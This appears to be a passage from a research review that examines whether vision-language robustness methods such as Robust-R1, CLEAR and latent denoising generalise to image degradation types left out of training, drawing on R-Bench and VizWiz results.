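Tang and colleagues list only the 16 degradation types in their training generator, so their tests of Robust-R1 on three standard benchmarks appear to use the same types. They also measure how well the model diagnoses damage on what they call an out-of-domain test set. The section they cite for it describes the same generator, so this set probably applies the same types of damage to new images.

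The same team trained *Robust-U1* on two sources, and the order of the stages happens to test transfer between them. The first stage used only ImageNet-C pairs, but Tang and colleagues measured the quality of the restored pictures on validation images from the Robust-R1 generator. Only about four of that generator's 16 degradation types (noise, motion blur, lens blur and compression) have a direct counterpart among the 15 in ImageNet-C. This stage still supplied most of the improvement in picture quality, so much of the restoration skill carried over to a different generator. Holding out blur from Robust-U1 would require removing it from both sources and repeating all three stages.

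R-Bench is the closest thing to a common held-out test for these methods. It has 33 types of degradation, more than the 16 in the training lists of CLEAR and Robust-R1, so some are probably new to the models. But R-Bench includes darkness, camera shake and compression, which all have counterparts in those lists. ImageNet-C also contains motion blur and compression.

The R-Bench results for the three methods don't separate degradation types seen in training from new ones. CLEAR gained 5.4 points on R-Bench, the same as on MMD-Bench at the highest severity. This suggests that its gain does not depend on its own test generator. However, CLEAR also gained 3.4 points on clean pictures in MMD-Bench, and Hao and colleagues report no R-Bench score on clean pictures.

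The teams could get a better answer without new training if they sorted R-Bench's 33 degradation types into those with a counterpart in training and those without, and reported the gain for each group. Each task has 495 questions, or about 15 per type if they are spread evenly. That is too few to score each type separately, but the two groups would be large enough to compare.

### Which gains hold on new damage

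Latent denoising has passed the broadest test, with all four corruption families held out of training. The table gives its average gain over the matched baseline, in points, at severity 5 on the same ten benchmarks as before.

| Model | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with SigLIP | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

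The gains are nearly even across families, and the largest is on weather. Classifiers trained on noisy images improved on noise but got worse on fog. Adding noise to a few tokens inside a language model does not seem to have that effect, but each family averages five types (four for noise), so a loss on fog alone could be hidden. For LLaVA with CLIP, the gain also grows with severity, from 0.9 points on clean images to about 1.6 at severity 3 and 2.3 at severity 5. A purely general improvement would be unlikely to grow in this way.

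The evidence is weaker on real photographs. On VizWiz, the three models gained 0.8, 3.4 and 2.0 points over their baselines. These gains are close to their average gains on clean benchmarks, so they may mostly reflect the same general improvement. Parikh and colleagues could use Chiu and colleagues' fault labels, where they cover the same photographs, to score the faulty and good ones separately.

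RobustVisRAG has the largest gain on real camera damage, matching its gain on synthetic damage. If its training data contained no real photographs, this is good evidence that the training carries over to them, but only for documents. RobustVisRAG has no published test with a whole family of degradations left out of training.

Several other methods did poorly on types of damage left out of their training. Malik and colleagues' attack-resistant encoder was weakest on fog and low contrast, the same two weaknesses that Yin and colleagues tried to explain in classifiers. Ravula and colleagues' CLIP student was trained on blur and noise and did poorly on compression. The restoration model NAFNet, probably trained only on motion blur, did not help with defocus blur, so training on one type of blur does not always help with another. Self-captioning's gain on noisy images was too small to count as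 a success or a failure.

CLEAR, Robust-R1, Robust-U1 and SpaceDG have no published results with a degradation type or family deliberately left out of training. Their gains may carry over to unseen degradations, and R-Bench gives some reason to expect this for CLEAR and Robust-U1. Robust-R1 would take the least compute to check, because its training set has only 10,000 images and its encoder stays frozen. Four more training runs, each leaving out one family, would show how much of its gain depends on training with the degradations used in the test.
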